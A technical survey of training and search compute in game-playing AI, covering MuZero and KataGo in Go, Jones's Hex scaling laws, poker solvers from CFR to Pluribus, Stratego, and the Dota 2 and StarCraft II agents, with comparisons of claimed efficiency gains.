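On a 9 × 9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. On the full board with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero did at least as well as MuZero. Using two simulations instead of 200 cuts the search for each training move by a factor of 100, but total compute may fall by less, because a program that searches less may need more games to reach the same strength. The paper plots strength against experience for each number of simulations, but doesn't give an overall factor for the reduction in compute, such as KataGo's 50.

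### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's later gains came from both better methods and far more compute. By 2022 its latest networks had taken over 15,000 GPU-days to train, compared with 513 for the 19-day run, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Volunteers have supplied the training games since November 2020, with more than 95 million of them by mid-2026, according to the project's website.

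Some recent improvements to KataGo needed little new data. In March 2026 an outside contributor released a strong network trained mostly on the existing public games with a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. A larger network followed in April and became the project's highest-rated. That summer KataGo also adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, a post by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed.

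KataGo's Elo graph doesn't measure efficiency, because the rating games give each network the same number of simulations and larger networks therefore get more compute. By the website's estimate, doubling a network's speed adds 150 to 250 points, so a network half as fast needs a lead of that size to play equally well in the same amount of time. The ratings may also be somewhat inflated because KataGo's networks play only each other.

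A match in July 2026 gave a rare outside measurement of KataGo's strength. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, puts the handicap at about 17 points of territory. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while Shin thought. The three games suggest that KataGo was about two stones stronger than Shin under these limits, but more compute during play might well have widened the gap.

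High average strength has coexisted with exploitable weaknesses in Go programs, including KataGo, so Elo does not measure worst-case play.

### Jones's experiments with Hex

KataGo's ablations compare methods at one scale. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, kept the method the same and studied how strength changes with compute. The study trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex, a game where two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex can be played on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty of the game as well as the compute.

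The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and the networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and matched the versions for each board size against each other, with 1,024 games per pair. The ratings use MoHex, an existing program that plays these boards perfectly, as the zero point. The whole project took about 600 GPU-hours.

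For each board size, Jones took the highest rating that any network reached with a given amount of training compute. Between random play and perfect play, these best ratings closely follow

Elo = 510 × log10(C) − 430 × b − 4400,

where C is training compute in FLOP and b is the width of the board. Ten times the compute adds about 500 points. Each step up in board size costs 430 points, which takes seven times the compute to recover. On a 9 × 9 board the formula gives perfect play at about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP.

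Curves fitted only to small boards predicted the results on larger ones well, and the errors shrank quickly as Jones added more board sizes to the fit. A researcher could therefore measure a method on small games that need little compute and estimate how much a harder game would need. This has been shown only on boards up to 9 × 9, in a game with very simple rules.

Jones then varied the length of the search during play. On the 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play at the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the compute per move, until the search was down to a single position.

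Suppose a program has trained with 10^14 FLOP and searches 300 positions per move. One of Jones's networks takes about 500,000 operations per position, so each move takes 1.5 × 10^8. At Jones's exchange rate between training and search, a program trained with 10^15 FLOP needs only 20 positions, or 10^7 operations, to play equally well. The extra training takes 9 × 10^14 FLOP and saves 1.4 × 10^8 on every move, so it reduces total compute only after about 6.4 million moves, or over 200,000 games at 30 moves each. Longer training therefore uses much more compute than longer search for a single match, but less for a program that thousands of people use every day.

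The rate at which training compute and play-time compute can replace each other surprised Jones, who had expected play to need much less compute than training. It does need less per move, since a search has to solve only the current position while training has to prepare for all positions.

### Scaling laws in other games

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They found that if two programs use training compute C₁ and C₂, each with the best network size for its budget, the first program's expected score is

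1 / (1 + (C₂/C₁)^α).

This is the Elo formula with a rating that rises 400 × α points for every tenfold increase in compute. The exponent α was 0.55 in both games, versus about 1.3 in Jones's data.

| Game | α | Elo per tenfold increase | Elo per doubling | Score with twice the opponent's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.3 | 510 | 154 | 71% |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 66 | 59% |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 66 | 59% |

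Neumann and Gros couldn't explain the difference. It may come from the games, or from the networks, since Jones varied both depth and width while Neumann and Gros varied only width.

How much algorithmic progress an Elo gain represents depends on the game. A new method that gains 100 Elo points is equivalent to 1.6 times the training compute in Hex but 2.9 times in Connect Four. In KataGo's ablations, where each doubling of training was worth roughly 165 to 265 points, the same gain would be equivalent to only 1.3 to 1.5 times.

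Neumann and Gros also measured how strength depends on network size when training time is not the limit. The exponent was 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. The best network size grew as about the 0.62 power of compute, which matches 0.55 divided by 0.88. With ten times the compute, the network should be about four times larger and train on about 2.4 times as many positions. Training should also stop well before the network's strength levels off.

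By this rule, the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to 100 times too small for the compute DeepMind used. That is a long extrapolation from networks of at most 256 neurons per layer playing much simpler games. The rule also doesn't account for smaller networks being able to search more positions with the same compute. For this reason, the largest networks lost their lead when Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four programs the same compute per move.

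Larger networks can play worse. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), strength at checkers and Oware, an African board game, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware networks trained with other settings became stronger, so the programs had not reached perfect play. In both games, many lines of play lead to the same few endings, so late positions appear unusually often in the training data. The largest networks predicted these positions better but early positions worse, although the early ones matter more for winning.

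## Computing poker strategies from counterfactual regret minimization to Pluribus

Unlike chess and Go players, who can see the whole position, poker players can't see each other's cards. Programs that play poker well come mostly from a separate family of algorithms, for which the reported reductions in computation are very large. Libratus, which beat professionals at two-player poker in 2017, is usually said to have used about 15 million core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour). Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, used 12,400 core-hours.

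### Why hidden cards defeat ordinary search

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, by Brown, Sandholm and Amos, uses a version of rock-paper-scissors as an example. A win is worth 1 point, or 2 if either player chose Scissors. The best strategy is to play Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, every move scores 0 on average. For instance, Scissors loses 2 points to Rock as often as it wins 2 from Paper.

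In rock-paper-scissors, a chess-style search that looks one move ahead and assumes the opponent then plays perfectly will value all three moves at 0. It might choose Rock every time, and an opponent who noticed could win every game with Paper. Similarly, a poker bet with the best possible hand earns little if the player never bets with anything else, because the opponents will fold. The value of a move depends on how often the player makes it and on what the player would have done with other cards.

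Poker programs look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average if the players alternate seats. A strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses to its strongest possible opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. Researchers measure it in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A player who folds every hand of two-player poker loses 750 mbb.

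### Regret matching

An action's regret is the score it would have earned minus the score that the player's strategy earned on average. Regret matching adds up the regrets R(a) from all rounds so far and sets

probability of action a = max(R(a), 0) / sum of max(R(b), 0) over all actions b.

If no action has positive regret, all are equally likely. The table shows three rounds of ordinary rock-paper-scissors for one player, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1. Each group of three numbers gives the values for Rock, Paper and Scissors, in that order.

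| Round | Player's probabilities | Opponent's move | Player's average score | Regret added | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Paper | 0 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | Rock | −1 | 1, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | Scissors | −2/3 | 5/3, −1/3, 2/3 | 5/3, 5/3, 5/3 |

In round 4 the player again chooses each move a third of the time. The strategy can change sharply from one round to the next, so the useful result is the average over all rounds. After three rounds that average is 1/9 Rock, 1/3 Paper and 5/9 Scissors, which loses 2/9 of a point per game to an opponent who always plays Rock.

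With A actions whose scores span a range L, the average regret after T rounds is at most L√(A/T), whatever the opponent does. If both players use the rule and neither has an average regret above ε, their average strategies are within 2ε of an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, 120,000 rounds guarantee an average regret of at most 0.01, and halving that bound takes four times as many rounds.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

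Applying regret matching directly to poker would require tracking a regret for every complete plan of play, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) showed that running the rule separately at each information set is enough. An information set is a group of situations that the player can't tell apart. In poker, all deals that give a player the same cards and are followed by the same bets form one information set.

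Their algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), plays against itself. On each round it adds this amount to the regret of action a at information set I:

(probability that the cards and the opponent's play allow I) × (value of a at I − value of the current strategy at I).

The regret is called counterfactual because the probability leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to reach I. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is no larger than the sum of the positive regrets at the information sets. Average regret therefore still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, though the bound is multiplied by the number of information sets. One pass through the game tree computes all the values and updates, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021).

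A full pass still takes a lot of computation. Two-player limit hold'em, in which the size of each bet is fixed, has about 9 × 10^17 states. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands into ten groups at each betting round and treated the hands in a group as identical, which reduced the game to 1.65 × 10^12 states. They then sampled one combination of groups per iteration, so each iteration visited only 18,496 states. Sampling increases the number of iterations needed, but only by about the square root of the factor by which it reduces the work per iteration.

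Two billion iterations took under 14 days on four processors and produced a strategy with an exploitability of 2.2 mbb, down from just under 13 mbb after 200 million iterations. Ten times as many iterations therefore reduced exploitability nearly sixfold, whereas a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations, would have reduced it about threefold. Both exploitability figures apply only within the simplified game. In real poker, an opponent can also exploit the differences between hands that the program treats as identical.

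### CFR+ and the near-solution of limit hold'em

An action that does badly early can build up a large negative regret, and ordinary regret matching won't use it again until later gains bring its total above zero. A variant called CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after every round. In the table above, Rock's total after round 1 would become 0 instead of −1. After round 2 the totals would be 1, 2 and 1, so the player would choose Rock a quarter of the time instead of never. CFR+ also gives later rounds more weight in the average strategy.

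CFR+ has the same 1/√T guarantee as CFR but is much faster in practice. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) describe in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* how their program Cepheus used it to solve limit hold'em almost exactly, without grouping different hands. The computation took 900 core-years, or 68 days on 4,800 processors. Compression cut the storage from 262 to 10.9 tebibytes. The final exploitability was 0.986 mbb, so small that a lifetime of play wouldn't reliably distinguish Cepheus from a perfect player. According to *Heads-up limit poker is solved* (2017), CFR+ made it possible to solve games a thousand times larger than before.

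Later variants reduce the influence of early rounds further. In *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, Brown and Sandholm (2018) found a variant that beat CFR+ in every game they tested. Linear CFR, which Pluribus uses, multiplies the regrets from round t by t. After 1,000 rounds, the first round has a weight of about two millionths, compared with a thousandth in ordinary CFR. The lower weight helps because the first round consists of random play.

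### Search during play

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount they have, which gives the two-player version about 10^161 decision points. Programs simplify it by grouping hands and considering only a few bet sizes. Older programs computed a strategy for the simplified game in advance, looked up each move, and rounded an unexpected bet of, say, $150 to a size included in that game. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that, in a small test game, rounding gave an exploitability of 1,465 mbb, and computing a fresh response to the actual bet reduced it to 119 mbb.

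The poker program Libratus follows a precomputed strategy (the blueprint) for the first two of the four betting rounds. From the third round onwards, it solves the rest of the hand in real time, treating every combination of cards separately. It can't assume that the opponent has been following the blueprint, because a real opponent may not. In one test game, solving under that assumption raised exploitability from 41 mbb to 397 mbb.

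For most of these calculations, Libratus therefore gives the opponent an imaginary choice for each hand they might hold. They can play on or take the blueprint's estimate of the hand's value. Libratus searches for a strategy that gives the opponent as little reason as possible to play on. In the same test game, this reduced exploitability to under 10 mbb. Each night during its match against professionals, Libratus also computed responses to three bet sizes that the professionals had been using and its blueprint lacked.

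Search accounted for much of Libratus's strength. The blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, by 8 ± 15 mbb, while the full program won by 63 ± 28.

*DeepStack* (Moravcik, 2017) describes a program that searches from the first betting round and stops before the end of the hand. A neural network then estimates what each possible hand is worth, given the probabilities of all the hands each player might hold. This avoids the rock-paper-scissors problem, because the estimate changes when the player's strategy changes. But the network must run again after every such change, about 500 times per search. Training it took over a million core-hours.

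Brown and colleagues found a method that needs far less compute. When their search reaches its depth limit, the opponent picks one of several ways to play the rest of the hand, such as following the blueprint, folding more often or raising more often. A lopsided strategy then scores badly because the opponent can pick an option that exploits it, just as a player who always plays Rock loses to Paper. Pluribus extends the method by letting every remaining player, including itself, choose among four such options.

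### Compute and results

The ± figures are 95% intervals. "Heads-up" means two-player.

| Program | Game | Core-hours before play | Memory before play | Hardware during play | Result (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus (2015) | heads-up limit | 7.9 million | 10.9 TiB, compressed | – | exploitability 0.986 |
| Baby Tartanian8 (2016) | heads-up no-limit | 2 million | 18 TB | looks up its moves | beat the program Slumbot by 36 ± 12 |
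| DeepStack (2017) | heads-up no-limit | over 1 million | – | – | beat professionals who don't specialise in heads-up play |
| Libratus (2017) | heads-up no-limit | 6 million for the blueprint | terabytes | 50 computers with 28 cores each | beat four specialists by 147 ± 77 |
| Modicum (2018) | heads-up no-limit | 700 | 16 GB | 4 cores | beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6 ± 5 and Slumbot by 11 ± 9 |
| Pluribus (2019) | six-player no-limit | 12,400 | under 512 GB | 28 cores, under 128 GB | beat five professionals at a time by 48 ± 49, and single professionals facing five copies by 32 ± 29 |

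The evidence for Pluribus's superiority is weaker than the evidence for Libratus's. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports two experiments of 10,000 hands each, with a correction that removed most of the luck of the cards. In the first, a one-sided test gave a probability of 0.028 that a program no better than the five professionals would have done as well by luck. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.056, slightly above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The second experiment's result is below the threshold on both tests, at 0.014 one-sided and about 0.03 two-sided.

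### Testing the comparison between Libratus and Pluribus

Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm developed Libratus, compares Libratus's 15 million core-hours with Pluribus's 12,400, a factor of about 1,200. The two figures cover different work. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that the project used 25 million core-hours in total: 13 million for experiments and evaluation, 6 million for the blueprint, 3 million for search and 3 million for the nightly improvements. Pluribus's 12,400 core-hours are for its blueprint alone. Comparing only the blueprints gives a factor of about 480.

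Part of that saving comes from moving work from preparation to play. Pluribus normally relies on its blueprint only in the first betting round, so it can sort later hands into just 200 groups per round. Libratus needed a detailed blueprint for two rounds. But Pluribus also used less compute during play. If Libratus's 3 million core-hours of search all went into its 120,000-hand match, it used 25 core-hours per hand. Pluribus used about 0.16, at 20 seconds per hand on 28 cores. Its searches can stop before the end of the hand, while Libratus's always ran to the end.

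The games are different too. Six players make the full game tree much larger, but most of them fold right away, which leaves fewer hands to consider. Brown and Sandholm say that this makes their kind of search about four times faster (*Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, 2019). Players also started each hand with $10,000 instead of the $20,000 in Libratus's match, which allowed fewer sequences of bets.

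Equilibrium guarantees weaken with more than two players. Suppose several people each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but if each person picks an equilibrium independently, their points probably won't be evenly spaced. An equilibrium strategy can therefore lose in six-player poker, and CFR isn't guaranteed to find one. Brown and Sandholm aimed simply to beat strong humans, so there is no common opponent or measure of exploitability to show that the two programs are equally strong. The factor of 480 reflects a different game and a different standard of success as well as better methods.

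Modicum is a fairer test, because it played the same game as Baby Tartanian8 and narrowly beat it with about 1/2,900 of the precomputation. Modicum lost by 57 ± 13 mbb without search, and by 10 ± 8 mbb with search that assigned a single value to each position at the depth limit. It won only with the new search method. But Modicum also uses about 80 core-seconds per hand during play, while Baby Tartanian8 only looks up its moves. Modicum's total compute would therefore exceed Baby Tartanian8's after about 90 million hands, which is more than most poker programs will ever play.

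How much each technique contributed to Pluribus is less certain. Brown and Sandholm estimate that depth-limited search saved at least five orders of magnitude in compute and memory, that linear weighting saved a factor of 3, and that their way of skipping bad actions saved a factor of 2. They say measuring these effects would be too expensive. The first estimate compares Pluribus with a six-player program that would search to the end of every hand, but nobody had built such a program.

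### From ReBeL to Stratego

ReBeL (2020) combined a value network like DeepStack's with AlphaZero-style self-play. Student of Games (2023) used a single algorithm for games with and without hidden information, including chess, Go and poker.

Methods that track every possible hand become impractical when too much information is hidden. A hold'em player can have 1,326 hands, but in Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, there are more than 10^33 arrangements. DeepMind's DeepNash reached the level of human experts at Stratego in 2022, according to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but the best humans were still stronger.

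Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, overcame this with a program called Ataraxos. When information is hidden, ordinary self-play tends to cycle through strategies, as when one player shifts to Paper, the other to Scissors and the first to Rock. Ataraxos limits this cycling by penalising extreme strategies, heavily at first and then less, while making smaller and smaller updates. During play, a second network generates likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces. Ataraxos tries its candidate moves against these samples, then makes one more learning update for the current decision only.

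Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training cost a few thousand dollars, while earlier industrial research on the game had used millions of dollars' worth of computation. Chip prices and a very fast simulator also affect dollar costs, so the difference isn't due to better learning alone. The same techniques set a record in two-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with about a hundredth of the compute used for the previous record.

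Other games with hidden information have followed. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports superhuman play in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a program to play the real-time strategy game Generals.io. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Training only on the moves that turned out best compared with expectations halved the computation needed for each training iteration.

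## Training compute of the Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents

The agents for Dota 2 and StarCraft II, two commercial games with professional leagues, used far more compute than the Generals.io program, which trained for a week on four GPUs. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, over ten months on up to about 3,000 GPUs. DeepMind trained its StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, for 44 days on 3,072 TPU cores.

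In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one hero. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command up to hundreds of units. Players of both games see only what is near their own units. The figures below come from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) and *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues).

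| Game | Decisions per game | Options per decision | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 80 | 35 | no |
| Go | 150 | 250 | no |
| Dota 2 | about 20,000 | 8,000 to 80,000 | yes |
| StarCraft II | thousands | about 10^26 | yes |

A win or loss after 20,000 decisions gives very little information about which decisions were good, so an agent needs a huge number of games to learn from results. Neither agent uses a tree search like AlphaZero's, which would need a model of what the opponent is doing out of sight. Each agent's network picks actions directly, so nearly all of the compute goes into training.

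### Policy gradients and PPO

Both agents learn by a policy gradient method, which makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely. The weights θ of the network move in the direction

average of A(s,a) × ∇ log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. The advantage A(s,a) is how much better things went after the action than the value function had predicted. If the agent expected a reward of 0.5 and got 0.6, the advantage is +0.1 and the action becomes a little more likely.

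The trouble is that this direction is only reliable near the policy that played the games. A large step can ruin a good policy, and the next games will then be bad ones. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, limits the step. It compares the new probability of each action with the old one,

r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s),

and maximizes

average of min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

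where clip replaces any r outside the given range with the nearest end of the range. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage. Raising its probability to 12% increases the objective, but going further gains nothing. If the advantage was negative, there is nothing to gain from going below 8%. PPO's results also depend on implementation details that the formula leaves out.

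OpenAI added rewards for actions such as collecting resources and subtracted the opposing team's rewards. Berner and colleagues found these extra signals important for successful training. OpenAI also scripted some decisions, including the order in which heroes buy items.

### Batches and fresh experience

OpenAI Five's network had 159 million weights, and a separate copy controlled each of the five heroes. It played against its latest version in 80% of training games and against older versions in the rest. At the peak, each update used 120 samples of 16 consecutive steps on each of 1,536 GPUs, a total of 2.9 million steps.

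In small experiments early in training, training with a batch eight times larger reached the same skill about 2.5 times faster, which means it used about 3.2 times as much compute. The speed-up seemed to grow at higher skill levels, so large batches may have needed less extra compute later on.

Experience also went out of date quickly. Learning from games played by the agent about eight versions earlier, a matter of minutes, slowed training significantly. Using each piece of experience two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times sometimes prevented the agent from becoming competent. OpenAI therefore used nearly all its experience only once.

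### Surgery

Dota 2's publisher updated the game repeatedly during those ten months, and OpenAI also kept changing the agent. Restarting training after each change would have been too expensive, so OpenAI edited the trained network to let training continue, a procedure it called surgery.

When the agent gets a new input, such as the time until certain neutral monsters appear, surgery connects that input to the network with weights of zero. The network then plays exactly as before, but training can change those weights if the input proves useful. To widen a layer, surgery gives the new units random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. This doesn't work for the network's memory, whose outputs feed back into it, so when OpenAI doubled the memory's size, it used small random weights, chosen by trial to leave the agent's skill unharmed.

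Adding new actions required more care. A script originally handled buying dead heroes back into the game. When OpenAI gave the network control of this action, the network was at first worse at it than the script, and the agent began adapting its whole strategy to games in which every player misused the action. OpenAI solved this by introducing such changes in a small share of games and slowly raising the share to 100%.

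OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries, including one to adapt the agent to a new version of the game eight days before its match against OG, the world champions. OpenAI Five won that match 2–0 in April 2019. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4%, although humans abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. The match and the public games allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

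### Rerun and the fivefold saving

Afterwards OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final network, settings and version of the game.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 | 18 May to 12 July 2019 |
| Days of training | 180 | 55 |
| GPUs updating the network | 480 to 1,536 | 512 |
| Compute for updates (petaflop/s-days) | 770 ± 50 by the OG match, 820 ± 50 in total | 150 ± 5 |
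| The same in FLOP | 6.7 × 10^22 by the match | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Result | beat OG 2–0 | won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports this as a fivefold efficiency gain in two months, or a doubling every 25 days. Hernandez and Brown give the same warning as for their AlphaZero estimate, and add that some of the compute used in the original run was due to changes to the game.

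The estimated fivefold reduction in the compute needed to match OpenAI Five is, if anything, too low. Rerun's 98% win rate against OpenAI Five corresponds to a lead of about 680 Elo points, so Rerun must have matched it well before using 150 petaflop/s-days. The estimated doubling time is much harder to defend because it uses the two months Rerun took to train rather than the time between the two designs. Rerun started ten and a half months after OpenAI Five, and a fivefold gain over that period means efficiency doubled every four and a half months.

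Rerun needed less compute than the original OpenAI Five run because it used none on a smaller early network, old versions of the game or settings that didn't work. A better learning algorithm doesn't explain most of the saving, since both runs used PPO and had the same network by the end. OpenAI knew which settings to use because of the first run, so anyone starting from nothing in 2018 would have needed the compute of both, about 970 petaflop/s-days. Surgery also seems to have limited the original agent, which levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached.

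For the project as a whole, though, surgery probably saved a lot of compute and time. Twenty runs like Rerun, one after each major surgery, would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days instead of 820, and Berner and colleagues estimate that they would have taken 40 months instead of 10. They add that they would have made fewer changes without surgery.

All these figures leave out small experiments and false starts, and count only the arithmetic for updating the network, which accounted for about 30% of spending. GPUs choosing moves took another 30%, processors running the game 30%, and everything else 10%. Because the totals exclude self-play, they are hard to compare with the estimates for AlphaGo Zero, which consist almost entirely of it. AlphaGo Zero ran its network about 1,600 times per move, while OpenAI Five ran it once for each hero's decision. Including self-play would therefore add only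 about a third to OpenAI Five's total, if an update takes three times as much arithmetic as choosing a move.

Rerun trained on about 1.8 trillion steps of experience, based on about 56,000 versions with 32 updates each and 983,040 steps per update. This equals more than 7,000 years of play if each team's side of a game counts separately.

### AlphaStar: imitation, then a league

AlphaStar's network first learned to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded human games by roughly the top 22% of players. It also received a summary of each player's strategy, such as the first 20 buildings and units. DeepMind then trained it further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. This agent rated above 84% of ranked humans without any reinforcement learning.

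Human games mattered because good strategies are hard to find by chance. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it builds aircraft and uses them badly, and it has to get thousands of steps right before aircraft help it win. During reinforcement learning, AlphaStar therefore got extra reward for following strategies sampled from human games and a penalty for diverging from the imitation policy.

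AlphaStar's opponents came from a league of twelve learning agents, four for each of StarCraft II's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg). Three were main agents, which DeepMind wanted to be strong. Three main exploiters were trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and six league exploiters were trained to find weaknesses in the whole league. DeepMind regularly added frozen copies of each agent to the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

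A main agent played 35% of its games against current main agents and most of the rest against frozen players, facing harder opponents more often. The chance of drawing a given opponent was proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against it and p is a positive constant. With p = 1, an opponent the agent beats half the time appears five times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

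The exploiters supplied most of the variety. In the full table of results, DeepMind found about three million cycles in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Producing this variety took three-quarters of the training chips, because nine of the twelve agents were exploiters, which DeepMind never intended to deploy.

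Each agent used 32 third-generation TPUs with eight cores each, half for playing and half for learning. If each TPU has a peak speed of 420 trillion operations a second and averages a third of that, training the whole league took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. TPUs used for playing often run well below a third of their peak speed, so this estimate could easily be too high.

AlphaStar's final agents reached ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg on the official European server, which placed them at Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked players. AlphaStar viewed the map through a movable camera and could make at most 22 separate actions in any five seconds. It averaged 200 to 259 actions a minute depending on the race, compared with 234 to 317 for its human opponents. It played under anonymous accounts so that opponents could not study it and prepare a strategy against it.

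### What the ablations showed

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar's parts in a simpler setting, with one map, only Protoss, and reinforcement learning limited to 10 billion steps. Each row starting with a plus sign adds one part to the version above it.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| + penalty for drifting from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
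| + strategy summaries from human games | 1,540 |
| + main exploiters | 1,693 |
| + league exploiters | 1,824 |

On the same scale, the game's easiest built-in opponent rated 418 and its Elite opponent, the strongest that doesn't cheat, rated 603. The agent trained without human data was therefore worse than the easiest opponent. A longer run might have narrowed the gap, because each agent in the full league training learned from roughly twenty times as many steps, counting repeats.

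Adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating by 284 points, but exploiters also take compute to train, and the paper doesn't report how much the main agents would have gained from that compute. Agents trained by plain self-play were nearly as strong as those trained against the mixture of opponents (1,519 against 1,540) but forgot more. Their lowest win rate against their own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for agents trained against the mixture.

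In a separate test against fixed opponents, letting the value function see the opponent's units during training raised AlphaStar's average win rate from 22% to 82%. This was one of the largest effects, and the change requires almost no extra compute. The agent doesn't use the value function in real games, so this gives it no unfair advantage. None of these gains can be converted into compute savings, because nobody measured how much doubling AlphaStar's training would raise its Elo.

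### Agents trained on less

Tencent's TStarBot-X is the best documented attempt to reproduce AlphaStar's results with less compute. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) first copied AlphaStar's league, but their agents generated experience 73 times more slowly than AlphaStar's and learned from it 30 times more slowly. The copy failed because its main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks and stopped finding new strategies.

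To fix this, the team first trained some exploiters on human games featuring particular units, and used hand-written rules to teach the agent basic facts, such as which building a unit requires. The team also limited how much each agent could differ from an earlier version. After 57 days of training on 144 GPUs, the agent won 35 of 36 games against two Master and two Grandmaster players.

The factor of 73 overstates the saving. TStarBot-X trained for 13 days longer than AlphaStar, which reduces the gap in total experience to a factor of 56. It also learned only Zerg against Zerg, while AlphaStar learned three races, so the gap per race is a factor of about 19.

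ROA-Star, also from Tencent, gave its exploiters specific strategies to pursue and rewarded its agents for scouting. A table in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues, shows that for a single agent, ROA-Star ran 6.7 times fewer games at once than AlphaStar and learned from 4.5 times fewer steps per second, while using slightly more CPU cores. The paper also says that ROA-Star used orders of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar, but any saving beyond the table's figures would have to come from a smaller league or shorter training.

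ROA-Star's tests against humans were tougher than AlphaStar's in one way, because four professionals each played it repeatedly and could look for weaknesses. It won 35 games and lost 30. Huang and colleagues point out that Grandmasters had easily beaten AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds defensive towers beside the opponent's base.

| Agent | Races and maps | Hardware and time | Result against people |
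|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | three races, four maps | 3,072 TPU cores, 44 days | above 99.8% of ranked players |
| TStarBot-X | Zerg against Zerg, one map | 144 GPUs, 57 days | 35–1 against Masters and Grandmasters |
| ROA-Star | tested as Protoss against Protoss | 64 GPUs per agent | 35–30 against professionals |

There is less evidence for two other agents. *SCC* reports that its agent beat top professionals in a live event using an order of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar. SenseTime quotes a former Chinese champion, who works for the company, as saying that its agent DI-star was on a level with professionals after five weeks of training. The first released version plays only Zerg against Zerg, according to its project description on Ecosyste.ms.

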